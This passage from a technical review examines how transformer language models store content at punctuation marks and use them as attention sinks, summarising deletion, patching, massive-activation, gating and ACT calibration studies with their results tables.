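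The deletion experiments come closer to testing use. Razzhigaev and colleagues used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice academic questions, and BABILong, which hides simple facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated book text. They deleted all punctuation, all stopwords (common words such as "and" and "the") or only the articles. They also asked GPT-4o to remove only the stopwords and punctuation that a text could lose without changing its meaning. Accuracies are in percent:

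| Test and model | Original | No punctuation | No stopwords | No articles | GPT-4o's selection removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 38.6 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
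| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| BABILong, Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models often store key contextual signals in these tokens. On MMLU, though, deleting punctuation lowered scores by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, while deleting stopwords lowered them by 3.0 to 6.5. The models' baseline scores were only 11 to 18 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so a one-point loss is hard to interpret.

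Punctuation mattered more on BABILong, where deleting it lowered scores by 2.9 to 5.1 points. The model may have lost content stored at the punctuation, but without periods each fact also runs into the book text around it. That would make the fact's boundaries harder to find even if the model had never stored anything at a period. Deleting stopwords has a similar problem, because a question without its prepositions can be ambiguous.

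GPT-4o chose which tokens to delete in order to rule out changes in meaning, but the resulting text is just as unusual. On BABILong, these deletions hurt slightly more than deleting every stopword and punctuation mark, both for Mistral 7B (31.2% against 31.4%) and for Qwen2.5-1.5B (30.8% against 32.2%). If the harm came from losing information stored in these tokens, removing some of them should not do more damage than removing all of them.

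Articles are also a problem for the storage account, because they belong to the class with the best reconstruction scores, yet Llama-3-8B did no worse on BABILong without them. *What Layers When* (2025) also reports a difference between articles and punctuation, in a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters with trainable gates that let it skip computation for less important tokens. Punctuation and the start-of-text token had very high gate values, while articles, prepositions and pronouns had lower values than content words. A high gate value doesn't show that a token stores content, because the start token has one even though the causal mask prevents it from collecting content from other tokens.

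Punctuation may store information even if deleting it hurts performance only slightly, because the model might collect the same information at the next word when a period is missing. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by masking the tokens so that the test question could not attend to them, but Razzhigaev and colleagues did not run that comparison.

### Deletion in newer models

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer instruction-tuned models on questions that had been lowercased and stripped of punctuation. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and included Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. On average, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 0.1 on MMLU-Pro, 0.8 on TruthfulQA and 4.5 on HumanEval (writing Python functions). Only the HumanEval loss was larger than its standard deviation across models and random seeds.

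These figures combine the effects of case and punctuation, so the loss from punctuation alone is probably even smaller. But the answer options and formatting instructions kept their punctuation, so the models still had some marks where they could collect information. Dropping every second article or preposition lowered scores by at most 0.7 points on any benchmark. The loss from removing stopwords was much larger in the 2025 study, which deleted all of them and used a broader list.

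Rewriting the questions as casual speech did more damage, lowering scores on GSM8K by 5.7 points. The rewritten questions averaged 0.8 periods instead of 2.4, and 18.3 commas instead of 2.2. One question set a limit of 1,000 plays for each of two DVDs. Llama-3.1-8B applied the limit to each DVD in the original, but to both DVDs together when the rewrite put the limit in the middle of a long chain of clauses. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on sentence structure than on punctuation marks to determine which facts belong together. The rewrites also added fillers and changed the wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sentence boundaries.

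Averages can also hide the large effects of deleting single tokens. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes deleting one token at a time from questions given to GPT-5.2. Some deletions made accuracy collapse completely, while others raised it. The tokens that mattered differed between nearly identical questions, so a large drop after deleting one comma would be weak evidence about commas in general.

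### Erasing periods and question marks inside a model

Chauhan and colleagues left the text unchanged. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on RuleTaker, a collection of short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Each answer is True, False or Unknown. The fine-tuned models reached 93 to 96% accuracy.

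They then tested whether punctuation was necessary or sufficient at each layer. To test necessity, they set the representations of the periods and the question mark to zero and kept everything else. To test sufficiency, they kept only those representations and zeroed the rest. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and in none of Gemma's. In DeepSeek, it was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient but not necessary in layers 12, 15 and 17, so other tokens must have held enough information to replace it.

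In GPT-2, periods and question marks were sufficient in layers 7 to 11, counting from 0, and the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. This is less surprising because the question mark is the final token in the example prompts, so it is probably also the target position, where the model gives its answer. Any token in that position, punctuation or not, would become necessary and sufficient by the last layer. If the other two models answered from a token after the question mark, that could explain some of the difference from GPT-2.

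Some of the harm from zeroing may also come from spoofing. Chauhan and colleagues ran these tests only on punctuation, so their results don't rule out that erasing the same number of nouns would do as much harm.

### From the sentence to the period to the question mark

Chauhan and colleagues tested the period and the question mark separately only in GPT-2. In layers 0 to 4, the periods were necessary but not sufficient. At layer 7, keeping only the periods or only the question mark gave high accuracy, and the question mark alone remained sufficient through layer 11. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from the periods to the question mark at layer 7.

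The order fits that account, but either kind of token was sufficient at layer 7. The question mark may already have held the information, with the periods holding a second copy. The question mark was also sufficient at layer 4, but not at layers 5 and 6. Each layer adds to the existing representation, so information would not normally disappear for two layers and return. Zeroing may therefore have produced part of this pattern.

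Another result at layer 4 supports this. Chauhan and colleagues found that accuracy was high when the question mark was the only token left, but low when they erased just the periods and kept everything else, including the question mark. They suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To check, they kept the question mark, erased the periods and restored a growing share of the other tokens, from one in fifteen to four in five. Accuracy fell steadily. This confirms that restoring the other tokens lowers accuracy, but doesn't show why. Those tokens could compete with the question mark for attention, or sentences without their periods could disrupt the model's processing.

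Their interchange experiment, a form of activation patching, gives better evidence. For example, the prompt might begin "Dave is nice." and a second text "Ben is purple." They would copy the first period's representation from the second text into the prompt, then ask "Is Ben purple?" If the model answered as though it had read the second text, the period had carried the content across. They also tried copying the representations of the first sentence's words but not its period.

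In GPT-2, the effect of replacing the period peaked at layer 4, just as the effect of replacing the sentence's words finished falling. In DeepSeek, the success rate of replacing the period jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then returned to 20%, and the effect of replacing the words dropped sharply at the same layer. Both models seem to move the sentence's content to the period early. However, erasing the punctuation at layer 4 did not break DeepSeek, so the model probably had the same information elsewhere. In Gemma, replacing the period had a negligible effect.

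Chauhan and colleagues suggest that these differences might be due to how much text each model can handle, with GPT-2 having the shortest limit and Gemma the longest. But their own list of model properties gives DeepSeek a longer limit (16,000 tokens) than Gemma (8,000). They also mention that Gemma was trained partly by imitating a larger model. Because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data, three are too few to identify a cause.

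Fine-tuning is another possible explanation. Chauhan and colleagues updated all of GPT-2's weights, but trained only a small set of added parameters in DeepSeek and Gemma. RuleTaker consists of short factual sentences that each end in a period, and full fine-tuning may have taught GPT-2 to summarize each sentence at its period. The results do not show what GPT-2 does with periods in ordinary text.

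### What newer models keep at the period

The presence of sentence content at the period seems to depend much less on the model. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the final period of lists and sentences in seven models, including Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and GPT-OSS-20b. They approximated its representation with an equation:

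h ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a word and rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other, and W and b convert the sum to the right size. Adding the word vectors alone would give "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy" the same result, but pairing each word with its role keeps them distinct. They found this kind of structure in all seven models.

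*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) trained probes on the period's representation in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes identified the subject, verb and object of simple sentences with high accuracy. The paper's equation explained over 60% of the variation in the period's representation, compared with over 90% for models built to produce sentence summaries.

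Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment suggests that the models may not need this content, at least for a simple task. They gave the models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "actor". Replacing the subject's representation changed the answer in early layers, and replacing the final token's representation changed it in late layers. They describe no intermediate stage at the period. The final token can attend directly to "actor", so a summary at the period would add little, and patching one token at a time could miss a second copy stored there.

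Punctuation also did poorly when Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for useful content in written-out reasoning. They had a model solve an arithmetic problem step by step, then copied the representation of one token from that reasoning to the end of a prompt that asked for only the answer. The table shows how often the model then reached the right answer, in percent:

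| Source of the representation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Punctuation | 16.1 | 22.0 |
| People and objects | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |

Patches from punctuation barely helped Qwen. But patches from verbs often led the models to write out their reasoning, which could raise accuracy even if verbs carried no more information about the solution than periods did. Patches from numbers used in calculations did worse than those from punctuation in both models, although the numbers are relevant to the answer.

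Models in the same family can differ in how they use punctuation. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma was insensitive to its first period, while Gemma-3-27B relies heavily on a newline when it rhymes. A model may still track sentence boundaries when the effect at the period is negligible. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation down into a few active features from a large set. Some features tracked the distance from the last period or newline, mostly before layer 10. Information about the boundary is therefore available at the words that follow it as well as at the mark itself.

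Other features respond to the mark directly. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) found one feature in the small model SmolLM2 that is active at sentence-ending periods and ellipses, and another that covers a wider range of boundary markers. GPT5-mini described each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most strongly, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler did not intervene on the features to test whether SmolLM2 uses them.

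The evidence for the distance features in Gemma is also only correlational, but an observation by Sun and colleagues may help explain why deleting punctuation often has so little effect. The features that track paragraphs did not respond to extra newlines added purely for formatting, so they seem to follow real breaks in the text. If a model can recognize these breaks from the wording, it can probably still find many of them without punctuation.

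## Punctuation that draws attention but adds little content

A model can work almost as well without punctuation, yet some punctuation marks receive more attention than any word around them. Researchers have found this mismatch between attention and content in most transformers, usually at the first token of the text and, in some models, also at a period or newline.

### BERT's separator marker

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) measured the attention of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Each input had a marker at the start and a separator after each paragraph. Heads in early layers often attended to the opening marker, heads in middle layers to the separators, and heads in deep layers to periods and commas. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators received over half of all attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread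 evenly over 128 tokens.

Clark and colleagues concluded that attending to the separator in BERT works as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Some heads seemed to use the separator when their usual function did not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 attends from direct objects to their verbs, and from words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to the separator. The gradients also indicated that, from layer 5 onward, changing the attention weight on a separator had very little effect on BERT's loss. Clark and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that the separator stores a summary of the paragraph. Heads at the separator would have to attend to the paragraph's words to build one, but they put more than 90% of their attention on the two separators.

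That conclusion applies less securely to commas and periods, where Kobayashi and colleagues found a weaker link between large weights and short vectors.

### Dropping the first four tokens

Models that generate text similarly direct spare attention to the start of the input. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across this while trying to run chatbots on endless text. They limited the KV cache to the most recent tokens, but the predictions collapsed once the first tokens of the text dropped out of the cache.

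They measured the damage with perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Llama-2-13B had these perplexities on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Tokens kept in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first 4, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

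Four newlines worked almost as well as the original words, so the model did not depend on what those words meant. The first token also could not have held a summary, because it can attend only to itself.

Xiao and colleagues traced the collapse to the softmax. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and each of three other tokens a score of 0. The first token gets 98% of the attention and the others get 0.7% each. If the first token leaves the cache, the other three get 33% each, about 50 times more than before. A head that had been adding almost nothing now adds a large mixture of three irrelevant value vectors, and this happens in most layers at once.

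The effect varied a good deal between models. On a longer text, keeping four initial tokens lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 3,359.95 to 9.59 and MPT-7B's from 460.29 to 14.99, but it lowered Falcon-7B's only from 17.90 to 12.12. Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks.

Heavy attention to a sink adds little to the attention output because the sink's value vector is short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token's key still gets high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

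### Massive activations and the first period

The representations at these tokens contain a few very large numbers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a number whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer's output for a short text qualified. These massive activations appeared abruptly in layer 2, always in the same two coordinates, and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. From layer 3 onward, most attention went to the tokens that had them.

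Which tokens have them depends on the model:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B and its chat version |
| First token, delimiters, and some words such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

In the film-review prompt, LLaMA2-7B should therefore have an attention sink at the period after "A warm and funny film" but not at the period after "The plot drags badly". Two identical periods can have different functions in the same prompt, so an experiment that averages over all periods will mix those functions.

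Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. This pattern fits a sink better than an anchor. But the experiment did not change the other coordinates, so it does not show that the rest of the period's representation carries no content.

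Sun and colleagues suggest that delimiters suit the role of attention sink because they have little meaning of their own, so overwriting them loses little. This can be consistent with the finding that commas in Pythia-2.8b carried sentiment. A model that uses only the first period as a sink can still store content at all the other periods, and even a sink token has thousands of coordinates without massive activations, which could also hold content.

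A small formatting change can move a sink off a punctuation mark. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, gave Mistral-7B a text that began with an ordinary word, and the massive activations appeared at the first period instead of at the start. When they put a beginning-of-sequence token in front, the massive activations moved to that token and the period lost them. When they inserted the token after the first period, both had them. (Sun and colleagues list the first token as a site in Mistral-7B, perhaps because their texts opened with this special token.)

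Oh and colleagues also found that an MLP in an early layer creates the massive activations. Any information about whether a beginning-of-sequence token came earlier must therefore reach the period through attention in the first few layers. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing the weights behind this MLP's five largest outputs, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, lowered average accuracy from 73.0% to 39.4%.

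Oh and colleagues did not report whether moving Mistral's sink changed its answers. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a related change in models of about 120 million parameters and found that the damage depended on what the model had come to rely on in training. They measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In a model trained with a beginning-of-sequence token always in first place, removing that token lowered the share from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In a model trained without it, adding or removing the token made almost no difference, and about 65% of heads met the threshold for whichever token came first.

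### Idle heads, mixing and tags

The most common explanation of sinks is that they let a head do nothing. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token had the shortest.

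Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested why models need somewhere to put unused attention. They trained models of about one million parameters to find a value hidden among filler tokens. Models that also had to predict every token in the sequence put an average of 31.6% of their attention on the first token, while those that had to predict only the final answer put 4.9% there. This fits the idle-head account, because the filler is unpredictable and many positions therefore have nothing useful to attend to. However, the models are very small, and the 31.6% averages three training runs that gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The models also answered only about a third of the questions correctly, when returning any value from the text would have scored 25%.

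Barbero and colleagues propose a broader purpose. Each attention layer averages information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations can become too similar to tell apart. They call this over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down. Their analysis bounds how much a small change to token i at the input can affect token j after L layers:

‖∂vⱼ(L) / ∂vᵢ(0)‖ ≤ Cᴸ Σ ᾱ(L) ᾱ(L−1) … ᾱ(1)

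The sum covers every path from i to j that passes through one token per layer. Each ᾱ is the attention weight along one step of the path, summed over heads, with an extra term when the path stays at the same token. C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Attention weight on the first token leaves less for paths between other tokens, so a strong sink lowers the bound.

If this account is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that put more than 0.8 of their attention on the first token rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Small models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer sequences had many, though both groups had similar losses.

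Barbero and colleagues also changed "greatest" to "best" in a text given to Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the other tokens' representations when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. But removing a token that was always present in training can badly disrupt a model, as their own small models showed, so some of the spread may come from that disruption. The idle-head account can also explain the trend with size if heads in larger models are more specialized and so are idle more often. The two accounts are compatible because an idle head doesn't mix information between tokens.

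Neither explains well why a model would need extra sinks later in the text. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* that these later sinks mark segments. In their account, a sink attracts the attention of the tokens after it and adds the same vector, a tag, to each of them. Deeper layers can then use the tag to identify the tokens that belong together.

They show that this can work with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator:

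1. Each number xᵢ starts as the vector (xᵢ, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −s), where s is very large.
2. In the first layer, the tokens after the separator give it a score of s, far above their scores for one another, so nearly all their attention goes to it. The tokens before it cannot attend to it because of the causal mask.
3. The separator's value vector is (0, s). Adding it turns each later number into (xᵢ, s − 1), while the earlier numbers get no large tag. The separator adds the same vector to itself, which cancels its own −s.
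4. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to every token with a large second coordinate and reads the first coordinate. The result is the average of the numbers after the separator.

The separator supplies no information about the numbers' values, but without it the model could not determine which ones to average. Zhang and colleagues say that simple tasks like this one "necessitate" the mechanism, but their theorem gives one set of weights that works and doesn't rule out others.

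Their evidence from a trained model is more limited. In Phi-3 Medium, one head in layer 3 had two sinks, and the tokens after them formed clusters according to which sink they attended to. Similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. The researchers also removed half of the model's weights by different methods. Without demonstrations, the pruned models did about equally well on MMLU, but the one that kept its sinks improved more when demonstrations were added. That would make sense if tags keep demonstrations apart, although the methods must have affected much besides the sinks.

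Rizwan and colleagues call this account a "staging area" and write that it predicts the same measurable signature as the idle-head account. Both accounts do predict the same attention weights, but the idle-head account predicts a short value vector at the sink, while this one predicts a long vector that changes little from text to text. The first token's value vectors are short, which fits the idle-head account. Zhang and colleagues accept that account for the first token and propose tags only for later sinks, which in many models fall on punctuation. Measuring the value vectors at those later sinks would be a good way to test whether they act as tags.

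### Position or token identity

Sinks also differ in how they form. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) explain how they form in the smallest GPT-2. This model adds a learned position vector to each token, and each head adds a constant vector, or bias, to every query. The product of that bias and a token's key raises or lowers the token's attention score by the same amount for every query. This product is very large for the first position because the first layer's MLP turns that position's vector into a few massive activations that line up with the bias.

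They checked each step by altering the model and measuring the average attention on the first position, using 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code:

| Change | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Use the second position's vector at the first position | 0.017 |
| Swap the first two positions' signals after the MLP | 0.035 |
| Zero the three key columns that read the massive activations | 0.367 |
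| Zero three random key columns | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's word vector | 0.561 |

Removing all information about which word came first made almost no difference, so position alone determines GPT-2's sink. The same circuit can't explain sinks in general because, as Ran-Milo and colleagues point out, many models without a query bias or without learned position vectors still have sinks. In Mistral-7B, the token's identity clearly matters, because a period or a beginning-of-sequence token triggers massive activations, while an ordinary first word may not.

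*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) argues that a token's identity also determines whether it becomes a sink in NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. Mutisya and Mugane measured attention to the English source sentence from the part of the model that writes the translation. Across four African languages, the end-of-sequence token received 78 to 87% of this attention and words received 9 to 17%. Punctuation received only about 3%, so it was not a significant sink.

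However, the end-of-sequence token always comes last in the source, and Mutisya and Mugane did not move it or replace it with another token, so their results are consistent with a sink that depends on position, identity or both. They suggest that it receives so much attention because of its position at the boundary. Position can also matter in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Their sinks often shift from one step to the next, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026).

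### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If sinks exist because a head must spend all its attention, a head that can output nothing should not need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's usual output, X is the representation of the token doing the attending, and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function σ turns each entry of XW into a number between 0 and 1. The attention weights still sum to one, but a gate near 0 discards the result. They trained versions of a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for any token:

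| Gate | Attention on the first token (%) | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
| On head outputs, one gate shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| On head outputs, the same for every input | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |
| On head outputs, never below 0.5 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

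In the last row, a gate that can't close leaves the sink almost untouched. The ordinary gate was mostly closed, with an average value of 0.116. This difference is strong evidence that the first-token sink serves to switch heads off. It is also consistent with the over-mixing account, because a closed gate prevents mixing too.

Gating the value vectors removed most of the massive activations, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention, so an attention sink does not require massive activations. The gate that never closed improved perplexity even though the sink remained, so removing the sink can't be the only reason the gate helps.

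Removing the sink made little difference on texts of the length used in training. On RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, the smaller gated model scored 79.77 at 32,000 tokens and the ungated one 79.50. After Qiu and colleagues extended both models to 128,000 tokens with a method that rescales positions, the gated model scored 58.82 at that length and the ungated one 31.65. They suggest that an ungated model's sinks adapt poorly to the rescaling, but did not test that explanation separately.

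A gate does not always remove the sink. In the tiny models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, the gate lowered first-token attention only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between training runs. The gate's average value was 0.686, so it stayed mostly open.

Some recent models have adopted gates and also reduced the number of layers where a sink could form. *TokenGate* (2026) describes Qwen3.5-2B, in which every fourth layer uses ordinary attention with a sigmoid gate. The other layers summarize earlier text in a fixed-size memory and have no attention weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the gate in Qwen3.5 as a fix for attention sinks. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 has 69 fixed-memory layers and 24 gated attention layers, and note that its developers reported benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026)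 describes a similar mixture of layers.

Another approach changes the softmax so that the weights can sum to less than one:

weightᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with 1 added to the softmax denominator, and it still depended on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 without them, 19.90 with one and 18.01 with four. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models replace the 1 with a term that each head learns. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that GPT-OSS still relies on massive activations at the first token, because the added term has no value vector and can't supply a constant output. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained a sink in several heads when the same kind of term was tested. The term didn't consistently improve perplexity, and MiniMax left it out of the final design.

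Sinks are still common in current models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured ten models that take both images and text. In those with full attention in every layer, a single text token received 62 to 77% of the question's attention, except in Pixtral-12B, where it received 49%. The share was 10 to 22% in Gemma-4, where seven or eight layers have full attention and only those layers attend to the sink.

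### Delimiters in models without sinks

The gating results don't show what happens to punctuation, because Qiu and colleagues measured attention on the first token only. Rizwan and colleagues warn that a model with its sink elsewhere would score low on this measure even if it behaved just like a model with an ordinary sink. Mistral-7B without a beginning-of-sequence token is one example, because its massive activations are at the first period.

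Delimiters will probably keep a role in storing content. With or without gates, a period comes at the end of its sentence, which is a convenient place to store content about it. Pythia-2.8b also used content at its commas, separately from any constant function they had as sinks. McCoy and colleagues found a structured record of the sentence at its final period in GPT-OSS-20B, even though that model has a learned alternative to sinks. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-OSS-20B may still have a first-token sink and the finding does not show that the model uses the record.

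Using delimiters to tag segments seems more vulnerable to gating. According to Zhang and colleagues, later tokens get their tag by attending heavily to the separator. A gated head could still do this by opening its gate whenever the tag is useful, so if a delimiter remained a sink after gating, that would be good evidence that the sink does more than absorb spare attention.

Layers with fixed-size memory keep no separate key and value for a period, so later tokens can't attend directly to it in those layers. In Qwen3.5-2B, only six of the 24 layers let a head attend directly to a particular period or newline. A summary could still form at the period and reach later tokens through those six layers, or the fixed-size memory could carry the same information without punctuation having any special role.

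Gates also make such summaries harder to find. In a gated model, even a large attention weight on a long value vector contributes almost nothing if the gate is closed. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure would therefore have to include the gate to distinguish periods whose content the model uses from those that only absorb attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists strong delimiters among the typical sinks, but researchers still need to measure in each model whether a given delimiter holds little information.

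## Reducing attention to punctuation while the model runs

If a period takes a large share of a head's attention but contributes almost nothing to its output, moving some of that attention to other tokens might improve the model's answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) with ACT (Attention Calibration Technique), which changes attention weights as the model runs without changing its parameters. The models they used are now old, but researchers still compare later methods with ACT.

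### Counting sinks in Llama2-7B-chat

Yu and colleagues began by counting sinks in 1,800 prompts, 100 from each of 18 datasets. In each head, they flagged any token whose average attention exceeded 5/N, or five times an even share, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt.

| Token | Times flagged | Share of all flags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 1,621,135 | 48.2 |
| Period | 958,992 | 28.5 |
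| Newline | 636,902 | 18.9 |
| Colon | 65,078 | 1.9 |

These totals must include a token once for every head that flags it, since 1,800 prompts contain only 1,800 start tokens. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the start token passed the threshold in about 88% of the combinations of head and prompt.

The shares don't show how likely a given period is to be a sink, because a prompt can contain dozens of periods. Periods and newlines together have 98% as many flags as the start token, which is about what one extra sink per prompt would produce. Sun and colleagues had found this pattern in the same model, with massive activations at the first token and at the first period or newline. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found sinks in this model at the 1st and 11th tokens of an example, both with unusually long representation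 vectors and short key and value vectors. The "later sinks" in the count may therefore be mostly one period or newline per prompt.

ACT's threshold is also based only on attention, which Su and colleagues say is not enough to identify a sink. ACT would flag a heavily used anchor as readily as a sink. The word "Answer" accounted for over 46,000 flags, and Bai and colleagues found template words like it hard to remove.

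### How ACT moves the weight

Let A[k, t] be the weight that token k gives to token t in one head, and let S be the set of flagged tokens. ACT leaves the start token's weight as it is and does the following:

1. It multiplies the weight on each later sink s by a factor β, normally 0.4: Â[k, s] = βA[k, s].
2. It adds up the freed weight: F = Σₛ (A[k, s] − Â[k, s]).
3. It shares F among the unflagged tokens in proportion to the weights they already have: Â[k, t] = A[k, t] + F · A[k, t] / Σᵢ A[k, i], where i runs over the unflagged tokens.

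The published formula reverses the difference in step 2, giving new weight minus old. This must be a misprint, because the difference would then be negative whenever β is below 1. The ordinary tokens would lose weight too, and the row would not sum to one, although Yu and colleagues say it does.

Here is an invented row for the last colon of the film-review prompt, with the start token and the first period flagged and every other token at zero:

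| Token | Before | After | With the printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First period | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "funny" | 0.12 | 0.228 | 0.012 |
| "Positive" | 0.08 | 0.152 | 0.008 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

ACT multiplies the attention weights on both ordinary words by 1.9, so "funny" still gets one and a half times as much weight as "Positive". If the period's value vector is short, this is nearly the same as multiplying the head's output by 1.9.

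To choose which heads to edit, Yu and colleagues tried the edit on one head at a time, scored the model on 1,000 labelled questions per dataset, and kept the heads where accuracy rose. They skipped the first two layers and the last, which left around 900 heads and so about 900,000 model runs per dataset. Wang and colleagues trained the multipliers they used to re-weight label words, whereas Yu and colleagues' method, ACT, fixes the multiplier and uses the labelled questions to choose heads.

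### What ACT gained

On MMLU, the edit improved accuracy in more than 76.8% of the single-head trials. Editing the worst head lowered it by 0.39 points. These single-head effects were small, and applying ACT to all the selected heads of Llama2-7B-chat raised accuracy only from 46.50% to 46.82%. When heads were chosen using 300 labelled questions per dataset instead of 1,000, accuracy did not improve.

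Gains were larger on a set of seven other multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Demonstrations | Without ACT (%) | With ACT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 0 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 5 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 0 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 5 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 73.2 | 77.0 |
| Llama-30B | 0 | 61.9 | 69.2 |

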